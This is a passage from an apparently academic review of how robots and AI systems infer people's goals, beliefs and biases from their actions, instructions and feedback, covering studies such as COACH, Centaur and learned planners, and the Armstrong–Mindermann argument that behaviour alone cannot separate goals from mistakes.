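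A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either model alone, but a robot using it guessed the rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan construct an example of nine observations to show that a model can predict actions better yet infer objectives worse. The first human model makes the observations four times as probable as the second does, but the second gives the true objectives a higher joint probability, 14.8% against 12.5%. The example depends partly on a wrong prior. The robot gives two objectives equal probability although one is twice as common in the data, and the second model's error happens to compensate. With the right prior, the model that predicts better would also infer better.

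### Praise and correction as signals

People also teach by rewarding and punishing. Reinforcement learning programs usually treat a reward as a quantity to maximise. In the experiments that Ho and Griffiths review, people who trained such programs instead used rewards to signal whether the learner was heading in the right direction, and expected it to consider what they were trying to teach. Suppose the woman says "good" whenever the robot carries a plate towards the dishwasher. A robot that maximised praise could keep stepping back and forth without ever loading the plate.

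James MacGlashan and colleagues found that feedback also depends on how much the learner knows. Their participants trained either an agent that knew nothing or one that knew the best path to a goal. People gave the beginner a high reward for a fairly good but imperfect action, but gave the expert a low or even negative reward for the same action. A robot that took these rewards literally would conclude that people had changed their minds about the action.

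The pattern resembles a quantity called the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing with the learner's current policy, and V(s) is the value of following that policy from the start. If an action is worth 5 and the beginner's policy is worth 2, the advantage is 3. For an expert whose policy is worth 8, the advantage of an action worth 5 is −3. MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH, that treats human feedback as an advantage. The idea is close to the regret model of Knox and colleagues, except that regret compares an action with the best possible behaviour, whereas here the standard is the learner's current behaviour and rises as it improves.

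### Instructions and actions together

The easiest way to inform a robot is often to tell it something. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, built a program that infers the goal of a human-robot team from what the human says and what both of them do. The team moves through a maze to fetch one of four coloured gems, and the robot can pass keys and unlock doors. For an instruction u, observed actions a and a goal g, the program computes

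P(g | u, a) proportional to P(g) × P(u | π_g) × Π P(a | π_g),

where π_g is the team's joint policy for that goal and the product runs over the observed actions. The actions follow the Boltzmann formula. To get the probability of the instruction, the program finds the best plan for the goal and picks out the steps the robot would need to be told about, such as handing over a key. The language model GPT-3 then estimates how likely someone is to express those steps in the observed words.

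In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem, but the other gems are behind locked doors. She asks the robot to unlock the blue door. She would not need help to get the green gem, and the red gem is closer to a different door, so she probably wants the yellow or blue gem. Both the program and human observers inferred this before anyone had moved.

Ying and colleagues compared the program with 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. Each person judged 10 of 20 animated scenarios. The program's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.97 when both had the instructions, and at 0.93 when both had only the actions. The table shows the average probability given to the true goal.

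| Observer | Start | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 51% | 56% | 94% |
| People, actions only | 23% | 44% | 92% |
| Program, with instructions | 64% | 65% | 99% |
| Program, actions only | 25% | 55% | 98% |

The instructions helped most at the start, when a robot needs to decide how to help. By the end, the actions had made the goal clear in either case.

Ying and colleagues avoid recursive reasoning by treating the human and the robot as a single agent with one plan. They acknowledge that this is odd, because two people who already shared a plan would have no reason to talk about it. They also wrote the instructions themselves, so the speaker always asked for something useful. The program assumes that she describes the best plan and nearly always mentions the help she needs. It can make mistakes if she stands still for a few extra steps.

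### What the person thinks the robot knows

A person's model of the robot also affects actions that aren't meant to teach it anything. If the woman walks in a wide curve around a robot arm, she may want something on the other side of the room, or she may be afraid that the arm will swing out. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) infer both her goal and how she expects the robot to move. The calculation works like the earlier one for her choice of drink and her beliefs about the cupboards.

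In an online study, Brooks and Szafir had 102 people steer a figure past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased them. They told participants which strategy the robot would use and checked that participants understood. People's movements revealed something about the strategy they expected from the robot, but the inference was noisy. Because everyone had been told the truth, the study doesn't show how well a robot could detect a person's false belief about it.

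In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tested a program that tries to detect and correct such false beliefs. A person teaches a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins by placing one card at a time. Suppose red cards go into bin 1, blue cards into bin 2, and green cards into either. A teacher who keeps placing red and blue cards may think she has made the rule obvious, although the cards might also fit a rule about shape.

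The learner keeps several models of the teacher, with different degrees of two biases. She may choose cards that look typical of the rule and neglect those that would rule out alternatives, and she may expect feedback that fits the rule she has in mind. The learner gives more weight to the models that predict the cards she places, and uses them to estimate what she thinks it has learned. If this estimate differs enough from what it has learned, it tells her what she seems to be teaching and which alternative is still possible. Otherwise, it makes a single statement about something it is unsure of.

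Thirty-five people took part, and the analysis covers 30 of them. Each taught the second-order learner and two others that had no model of the teacher's beliefs. To make the comparison fair, these two also sometimes made two statements at once. One did so when the second-order model would have, and the other did so at random. Callaghan and colleagues measured how informative each chosen card was compared with the best one available. After two statements, people chose significantly more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the other two. After a single statement, the difference was significant only against the learner with random timing, which suggests that both the timing and the content of the feedback matter.

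The practical gains were smaller. People used fewer cards with the second-order learner than with the one with the same timing, but the overall difference between the three learners was not quite significant (p < 0.082). Teaching took about the same time with all three. People rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, 3.62 on average compared with 3.14 for each of the others, but they were no more confident that it had understood. Many said that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart. The researchers did not compare the program's estimates with what the teachers actually believed, so its feedback may have helped for other reasons, such as naming an alternative that the next card could rule out.

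### Legible robot motion

A robot can use the same reasoning to make its own goal clear to a person. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa called this kind of motion "legible" in 2013. If two cups stand side by side, an arm reaching for the left one can curve out to the left. The path is longer than a straight one, but the person soon sees which cup the arm is going for. In experiments by Ho and colleagues, people showing a partner which of three goals was the right one similarly chose the route that best ruled out the other two.

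*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) extends the idea from arm movements to plans made of separate steps. Its program looks for a plan that would make the observer as sure as possible of the robot's true goal, and can give extra weight to the early steps. It evaluates the plan using the observer's model of the robot, which may be wrong. For example, if the woman doesn't know that the arm can't reach over the kettle, she may misinterpret a detour around it. In tests on standard planning problems, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and some problems left little room for improving legibility.

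## Models of people learned from data

In most of the models described so far, a researcher specified how people choose and fit only a few numbers, such as β, to data. But people have many biases, false beliefs and mental shortcuts, and an engineer can't tell in advance which will matter in a particular kitchen. With enough recordings of what people do, a program might learn the whole model of human choice instead. Such programs have become good at predicting people's choices, but it is much harder to use them to infer what a person wants.

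### Predicting choices between gambles

Researchers have compared learned and hand-written models most thoroughly on choices between two gambles. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition in which entrants predicted what share of people would pick each gamble. Eleven numbers describe the payoffs and probabilities in a pair, and entrants could fit their models to people's choices on 90 pairs. Models by psychologists and economists generally beat standard machine learning, and the winner combined shortcuts that psychologists had already identified. Machine learning later improved on this result, but only with input features based on psychological theory. In a later competition with 210 training pairs, fairly generic machine learning beat the psychological models.

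Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) then collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs. They treated each theory as a restriction on what a neural network could learn. Under expected utility theory, a gamble with payoffs xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ has the value

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ),

and the network learns the function u. Under prospect theory, the value is Σ w(pᵢ) u(xᵢ), and the network also learns the weighting function w. In both cases the Boltzmann formula turns values into choice probabilities. The least restricted network skips values altogether and goes straight from the description of both gambles to the probability of a choice. Given all the data, it predicted better than any existing theory. A model that mixed several classic theories did equally well and needed far less data to get there.

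These networks differ in whether they contain an objective that a robot could use, which prediction scores don't measure. The unrestricted network, like the cloned model of the Overcooked players, has none. A network restricted to expected utility has one, but it may be misleading. Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. If the utility of $0 is set to zero, the restricted network can fit both answers only if $14 is worth a twentieth as much to the student as $100, and $78 is worth 95% as much. A robot would conclude that the student hardly cares about small sums or about anything above $78. Prospect theory explains the same answers mostly by how the student weighs probabilities. Fitting these two answers doesn't show which explanation is right, but choices over many other prizes would help to separate them.

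Ho and Griffiths warn that a learned model may also fail outside the kind of task it learned from. For example, a model trained on ten thousand choices between gambles may not help a robot predict which cupboard someone will open.

### Centaur

Centaur is an attempt to learn one model of people for many kinds of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly released language model, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They wrote each experiment out as text, giving the instructions and then what the participant saw and chose. Training penalized only errors in predicting the participant's responses.

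Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. The average error, measured as the negative log probability of the actual choice, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training, and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice a participant actually made. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments they compared.

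The test participants had done the same experiments as the people in the training data, so Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that were new to the model:

- **A new story.** Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships looking for treasure. In a version with magic carpets, Centaur's error was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a specialised model.
- **A new structure.** In a game of repeated choices among three options with unknown payoffs, the error was 0.42. A specialised model did badly, at 0.98, although Psych-101 does contain similar games with two options and with more than three.
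- **A new subject.** On logic questions from the law school admission test, the error was 1.65, against 1.92 for Llama. An error of 1.65 means a probability of about 19% for the answer a person gave. If the questions had the test's usual five options, an even guess would have done as well.

Centaur generalizes well to experiments that closely resemble those it was trained on, but the evidence for less similar ones is weaker. Binz and colleagues report gains on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

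Several critics doubt that Centaur chooses for the same reasons as people. According to Science (2025), some pointed out that it can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. If a household robot's model assumes that people never forget where the coffee is, the robot will attribute a forgetful person's detour to something else, perhaps to what she wants. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) calls Centaur a significant step in predicting behaviour but concludes that it is not yet a reliable stand-in for human participants.

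The most relevant criticism is that Centaur may not rely on the task instructions. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the specialised models. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested four of the tasks that Centaur had predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when the instructions were deleted, and again when a false instruction told it always to answer "J". It beat them on two when given only the person's sequence of choices. The paper attributes these results to Centaur exploiting statistical patterns in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

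Such patterns are useful for predicting people, who do repeat themselves, as the Overcooked players did, but they are a poor basis for inferring objectives. In a psychology experiment, participants learn their objective from the instructions. If a model gives a choice a probability of 64% whatever the instructions are, then seeing that choice does not change the odds between two objectives. Centaur does use the instructions to some extent, since it predicted significantly better with the original ones in all four tasks. How much it could learn about someone's objective depends on the size of that difference, and the tests measured only how well it works as a forward model.

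*Not Even Wrong* (2025), though critical of the work by Binz and colleagues, credits them with bringing many experiments into one format. It adds that with their method, researchers don't have to design a model for each task.

### Learning the planner to infer the reward

To infer objectives, a program has to learn the planner as a separate part, so that it can hold the planner fixed and search for the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a value iteration network. This is a neural network whose layers imitate a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each square in a grid from the values of its neighbours. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Because the network is differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change in any of the network's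 settings, or in the reward, would alter the policy. The program can therefore adjust the planner to fit behaviour when the reward is known, or adjust the reward when the planner is known.

If a person's planner and reward are both unknown, some other planner can always explain the same behaviour with a different reward, so Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and compared two further assumptions. The first was that the person's rewards are known in some tasks. The program learned the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others, much as Reddy and colleagues used known tasks to learn what people believe about a machine. The second was that the person is close to optimal. Without being given any of the person's rewards, the program trained the network to imitate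 a simulated perfect planner, made a first estimate of the rewards, and then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of demonstrator. One planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one looked only a few steps ahead, and one was overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would lead. Each kind also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula. To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues had a perfect planner pursue it and measured what share of the maximum true reward the planner earned.

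On average, learning the planner earned 89.5% with some known rewards and 86.4% without. The same network earned 79.7% when trained to assume Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when trained to assume perfect planning. Learning helped most with noisy demonstrators who discounted hyperbolically, earning almost 99% with known rewards, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption. For demonstrators without noise, assuming perfect planning worked about as well as learning. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because the demonstrator usually ended at the best square, and knowing that square is enough to do well.

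Shah and colleagues then replaced the neural network with an exact planner. For the perfect demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1%, while the learned planners earned between 86% and 89%. They conclude that the loss from planning with a neural network is much larger than the benefit of learning biases.

Their full results are somewhat more favorable to learning. The exact planner did better for all six demonstrators without noise, including the biased ones, but it earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator was a perfect planner with Boltzmann noise, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators. An exact planner that also allowed for noise would have made the comparison fairer. As it stands, the comparison suggests that a model written by hand is better than a learned one if it is roughly correct, but worse if it is badly wrong.

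The same experiments show how far prediction and inference can come apart. Shah and colleagues also measured how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next move after they had rearranged the walls. For the perfect demonstrator, the results were:

| Method | Share of maximum reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.9% | 62.0% |
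| Learned planner, starting close to optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted moves best inferred a useless reward, even though the one that predicted them worst inferred the best reward. High accuracy is hard for any method in these grids because several moves are often equally good. Without a starting assumption, the network can fit the behaviour equally well whether it gives high reward values to things the person wants or to things the person avoids. In the second case, a robot that maximises the inferred reward does harm.

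These results required 8,000 demonstrations on small grids, none of them from real people. Shah and colleagues also consider it a strong assumption that a person's biases are the same across tasks, because they probably differ. A robot that learned how someone plans her route to work might be wrong about how she plans dinner.

### Neural networks that infer beliefs and desires

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network, ToMnet, on the behaviour of many simulated agents in small grids. One part summarised an agent's past behaviour, another summarised the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. In a version of the false-belief test that psychologists give to children, an object moved while the agent couldn't see it, and the network predicted that the agent would still head for the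 object's old location.

The main drawback, as Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, is that the summaries in such a network are lists of numbers with no guaranteed meaning, so nobody can use the network to predict what the agent would do with a different belief. Their own network must estimate the agent's beliefs and desires before it predicts what the agent will do. Its input comes from simulated pedestrians who walk among 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat and places to attend class. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. One part of the network estimates preferences from ten past trips. Another estimates which places the pedestrian thinks are closed by comparing those trips with five recent ones, because someone who has stopped going to a favourite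 café may think it has shut. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and the current path.

The table shows how often each method ranked the true destination first when familiar pedestrians held combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training.

| Method | Half of the path | Three quarters | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
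| Network that sees only the path | 25.8% | 40.4% | 42.5% |
| Network trained to estimate beliefs and desires, but free to bypass them | 28.5% | 40.3% | 43.6% |
| Network that must use its estimates | 34.4% | 47.9% | 51.9% |
| Hand-built inverse planning | 34.0% | 48.3% | 94.4% |

Making the network use its estimates improved its predictions. A quarter of the way along the path, it was still behind inverse planning, at 19% against 25%, but at the halfway and three-quarter points it did about as well. Inverse planning also had the advantage of a good description of how the simulated pedestrians choose their routes. The last column shows a gap even though the pedestrian has reached the destination by then, because the network averages over the whole path and so gives little weight to where it ends.

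The network was much better at estimating preferences than beliefs. Doering and colleagues scored its detection of false beliefs by combining the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its findings that were correct. The network scored 33%, where 100% would be perfect. A version without the belief part predicted destinations about as well in the standard tests. The estimates can still be useful for predicting what would happen if a person's preferences were different. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those of someone looking for food, the predicted destinations shifted towards food. Across all such swaps, predictions for the new kind of place rose by between 13 and 34 percentage points on average.

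Training needed the true beliefs and preferences of every pedestrian, which the simulator could supply. Nobody has such labels for real people, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would reveal them. As in the tests with known rewards, the program learned to recognise mental states that someone had already specified.

### Language models in place of the planner

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people do and why, so a robot could use one as its human model without collecting any new data. Researchers usually still use Bayes' rule, with the language model providing the parts that are hard to write by hand.

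AutoToM, which Zhining Zhang, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to build the inverse-planning model itself. Given a description of events and a question about someone's mind, the program works roughly as follows:

1. The language model decides which variables matter, such as what the person saw, believed and wanted, and which moments to include.
2. It proposes possible values for the hidden variables and estimates how probable each link is, for example how likely someone who wants coffee is to open the near cupboard.
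3. The program combines these estimates by Bayes' rule.
4. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds a variable or another moment and repeats the calculation, provided the gain in certainty justifies the more complicated model.

In the kitchen example, a program that allowed for false beliefs would still give no goal a high probability after the first door, so it would also use the walk to the far cupboard. A program that started with a simpler model, in which the woman knows where everything is, might already give tea a high enough probability to stop there, with the wrong answer. Certainty is a convenient signal for when to revise a model, but it can mislead because a wrong model can also produce a high probability.

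*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a robot arm. A person and the robot build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how it should look from their own side, and the finished structure has to match both. For each picture the person might have, a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicts what the person would plausibly do. A second step compares these predictions with the person's actual moves, and their degree of agreement serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. This avoids solving a separate planning problem for every candidate goal. Conventional software then checks that each move the robot proposes is physically possible.

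Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot. All five finished the task both with the full system, in 5.2 steps on average, and with a version that used the same language model but didn't infer their goal, in 6.4 steps. Only one finished when the robot used a policy from reinforcement learning, and the other four gave up in frustration. The average trust score was 68.6 before the experiment. It was 84.9 for the full system, 81.1 for the version without goal inference, and 57.1 for the reinforcement learning policy.

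The results favour a language model over this particular learned policy more clearly than they favour goal inference. The two language-model versions differed by about one step and four points of trust among five people. The program had only four pictures to choose from and updated its probabilities only twice per task, though the true picture became more probable on average each time. In simulations, however, two reinforcement-learning policies working together succeeded in all 10 trials. Two language-model planners succeeded in 6 of 10, and mixed pairs never succeeded within the limit of 15 steps. The policies had learned to work with each other, which apparently didn't prepare them to work with a person.

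### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

A robot of this kind depends on the language model predicting realistically how people act. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking five models to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 of the gambling problems that Peterson and colleagues had collected. The models were Llama 3 in two sizes, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

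When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payoff. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The more capable models generally followed the rule more closely. Their predictions matched people's choices only moderately, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.64. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational. They correlated less with people's choices, but for three of the four models tested both ways, their average squared error was smaller. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to what people had done when the researchers asked it about monkeys instead.

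Liu and colleagues also tested how GPT-4o infers preferences from choices. In an earlier experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it instead of one. GPT-4o's ranking of the same choices correlated at 0.97 with people's and at 0.95 with that of a Bayesian model that assumes noisy rationality. For choices among electric shocks, where the reasoning is harder, the correlation with people fell to 0.87.

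Language models therefore seem to interpret choices much as people do, but people expect others to be more rational than they are. A robot that agrees with human observers can share this mistake, which is like assuming too high a β and makes the robot too sure of an objective after a single action. Sharing people's expectations may help when the woman in the kitchen is trying to show the robot something, because she probably expects it to read her actions as sensible. Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to match what people expect of each other and another to match what they do.

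Extra training can correct the predictions. Liu and colleagues report that Binz and Schulz fine-tuned a language model on the same gambling data and predicted people's choices about as well as Peterson's group had. Fine-tuning again requires thousands of recorded choices from the specific task.

The experiments on inference date from April and May 2024, and all five models are now several generations old. Research on newer models has mostly examined how the models themselves choose. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) finds them highly rational overall, especially the larger ones. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave prominent models a wide range of experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers. In tasks about beliefs, advanced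 large models often gave the rational answer.

A model may not choose the way it predicts people will choose, although Liu and colleagues found similar results for both in 2024. If the two are still similar in current models, a robot built on one might predict realistically how the woman in the kitchen treats risk but be too confident that she knows where the coffee is.

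## Whether behaviour alone can separate goals from mistakes

A person's choices can't show whether her loss aversion is a mistake or part of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that an observer who may assume anything about how a person errs can explain her behaviour by any reward function. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not narrow down the possible reward functions. If so, a robot has to start from assumptions about people that it could not have learned by watching them.

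### Any reward fits any behaviour

The proof has three premises:

- A person is a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and the planner p turns it into her policy, π = p(R).
- The observer sees only the policy. To leave aside the problem of limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know it completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise.
- The planner can be any function from reward functions to policies.

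For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. The ambiguity is still worse than the one that remains when people choose perfectly. Watching a person in more environments can reduce the latter, but it can't rule out a planner that ignores rewards in every environment.

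In the kitchen, the woman opens the near cupboard, sees tea, and walks on to the coffee. Someone who knows her would say that she wanted coffee and had forgotten where it was. The table lists five pairs that produce the same walk: this sensible pair of goal and mistake, its mirror image, and the three "degenerate" pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct.

| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of the detour | What a robot serving this reward would do |
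|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful, otherwise sensible | Coffee is good | She had forgotten where the coffee was | Label the door |
| Indifferent: returns this walk for any reward | 0 for everything | It has nothing to do with what she wants | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for all else | Each step was exactly what she wanted | Repeat the walk, detour included |
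| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for all else | Each step was the worst she could take | Anything except what she did |
| The forgetful planner, reversed | Coffee is bad | She looked in the wrong place for a drink she dislikes | Hide the coffee |

The reversed planner takes a reward function, flips its sign, and plans as the original planner would. If it is given the negative of the original reward function, the two sign changes cancel.

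In the Boltzmann model of noisy rationality, opposite preferences can also produce the same choices, because only the product of β and value enters the formula. Someone with β = 1 who values coffee 2 more than tea picks coffee 88% of the time, and so does someone with β = −1 who values tea 2 more than coffee. Designers rule out the second explanation by requiring β to be positive, an assumption that no record of a person's choices could justify. When Shah and colleagues trained a planning network without a starting assumption of this kind, it inferred a useless reward even when the demonstrator planned perfectly.

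### How much the robot could lose

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) to quantify the danger. A policy's regret under a reward function is the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve, minus the policy's own expected reward. If each reward lies between −1 and 1 and every reward function remains possible, then whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

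Say a robot brings either tea or coffee. The worst mistake is to bring a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which loses 2. A robot that always brings coffee risks this loss. If it tosses a coin instead, it loses 1 on average in the worst case. No other policy does better, because whenever a reward function R is possible, so is −R, and no policy can do well under both.

This is a statement about the worst case and does not make the worst case likely. A robot that considers some planners more probable than others will also consider some reward functions more probable. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

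P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. The theorem therefore leaves the robot needing a prior over planners, P(p), and the question is where it could come from.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Infinitely many curves fit any set of measurements, and scientists usually choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the same rule would pick out the sensible pair. They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

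A short program can turn the simplest pair that produces the woman's policy into a degenerate pair. It applies the simplest pair's planner to its reward function to get the policy, then turns the policy into either an indifferent planner or a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and each conversion adds 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits, whatever she really wants.

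Simplicity favours a degenerate pair only if the sensible pair is also longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but present as a conjecture. The sensible pair has to specify the size of every mistake. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of a person would give the size of this error for each item. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, since under them all of a person's actions are perfect or all are equally bad. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, which suggests that behaviour does not settle the matter. They also say that nobody has found a simple way to derive objectives from behaviour, despite a long search.

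These arguments have a gap. The sensible pair may be very long, but the policy is long too, and only the difference in length matters. If people really do pursue goals with a fallible planner, the shortest program for their behaviour may consist of exactly those goals and that planner. The degenerate pairs would then contain the same two parts inside the policy and be slightly longer. The best reply is that the sensible pair gives the size of every mistake as well as the policy, so it can be as short as the policy only if a short program can compute the mistakes from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a program, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody has a short program for human behaviour either.

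The mirror image is harder to dismiss, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it is about as simple as the original. Suppose the two changes of sign take 4 extra bits. A common simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so the odds against the mirror image would be 16 to 1. The robot would still put a probability of about 6% on the woman wanting the opposite of what she seems to want, and nothing she does could lower it.

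A robot deciding whether to brew coffee can't treat "she wants coffee" and "she wants to avoid coffee" as interchangeable, even if they predict the same behaviour. In physics, by contrast, an engineer can use either of two theories that agree about every possible experiment. This difference matters because one might suspect that the argument against inferring goals from behaviour alone would also defeat physics. A physicist could describe the history of the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people doubt that physicists can find better laws.

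### Does the programming language decide the result?

The length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in a language invented so that the sensible pair is written "0" and every other pair takes many pages. They prove it for languages that need only short programs for a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the sign of both. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. To design a language that favours the sensible pair, someone would have to build in knowledge of what people want, which would be another way of supplying the missing assumption.

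Human brains may resemble such a language. People can easily tell whether someone meant to do something or made a mistake, much as they find social skills easy, though both are very hard to program.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising programs that run slowly seems to count against the greedy planner, which has to check every available action against the policy. But if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards, a slightly longer version can recognise this kind of reward function and run the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated rules out all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the others.

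Machine-learning programs usually penalise complexity in less formal ways, called regularisation. Rohin Shah, who led the experiments with learned planners, discusses these methods in a note on Armstrong's shorter version of the argument. He thinks that the proof does not clearly extend to all of them, but that it suggests they would fail too.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information a normative assumption. *Normative assumptions: regret* defines this as an assumption that distinguishes between two pairs with the same policy. It can be a prior over pairs, or an extra rule for interpreting certain evidence, such as "if she says she regrets it, it was probably a mistake". No observation could confirm it, because the pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot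 derive what ought to be from what is.

Armstrong concludes that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a means of discovering it. One can accept the theorem without accepting this conclusion, because it may be a fact that the woman wanted coffee even if her behaviour alone can't establish it.

An assumption about the planner may not be enough. If the robot assumes that people are resource-rational, it can rule out the anti-greedy planner but not the greedy pair, in which she earns the maximum reward with almost no thought. To rule that out, the robot also needs an assumption about rewards, such as that they depend on the drink she ends up with and not on which doors she opens. This assumption is reasonable in a kitchen, but it would be wrong in a furniture shop if someone were opening cupboards to see what they are like inside.

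In the discussion under Armstrong's post, he and a reader disagree about whether a few obvious restrictions on the reward function would be enough. The reader says that he picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which should be enough to reject the reversed reward. Armstrong replies that each such judgement excludes some reward functions but leaves a vast number of others, and that excluding them all amounts to specifying the right one by hand. The reader answers that each judgement excludes a large share of the harmful ones, so a moderate number might be enough, but neither of them tests this. Another participant warns that even a mild assumption, such as "people do better than chance at getting what they want", could be wrong where human actions have effects that nobody understands.

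### Regret, answers and agreement

The most promising normative assumptions take people's own judgements as evidence. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong describes someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance. She says she is happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, she prefers the sword. That assumption still allows a strange alternative in which she prefers the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails because she is anti-rational.

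It helps to see whether she tries to get the sword. If she does, and says afterwards that she is glad to have it, a single rational planner explains both what she did and what she said. A planner that is rational in one and anti-rational in the other would be more complicated. A preference for simplicity is now useful, but only because of the earlier assumption about regret.

The assumption is also not always true. She may be speaking to the relative who gave her the phone, or she may regret every choice she makes. The robot would need to know when regret is genuine, and a complicated list of exceptions would again make mistakes hard to tell from wishes. Armstrong suggests asking people when their regret is genuine, which requires also assuming that their answers are correct.

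*Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* extends the same approach from regret to other things people say. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the theorem as one difficulty of learning from demonstrations and presents interactive feedback as an alternative. But a person's complete policy already includes their answer to every possible question, so the theorem applies to answers too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the related point that learning from stated preferences always requires a model, explicit or not, of how people arrive at them.

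Asking people what they want is still worthwhile, because it is much safer to assume that people usually mean what they say about drinks than that they always choose the drink that is best for them. Using both assumptions is safer still, because the robot can be careful when what a person says conflicts with what they choose.

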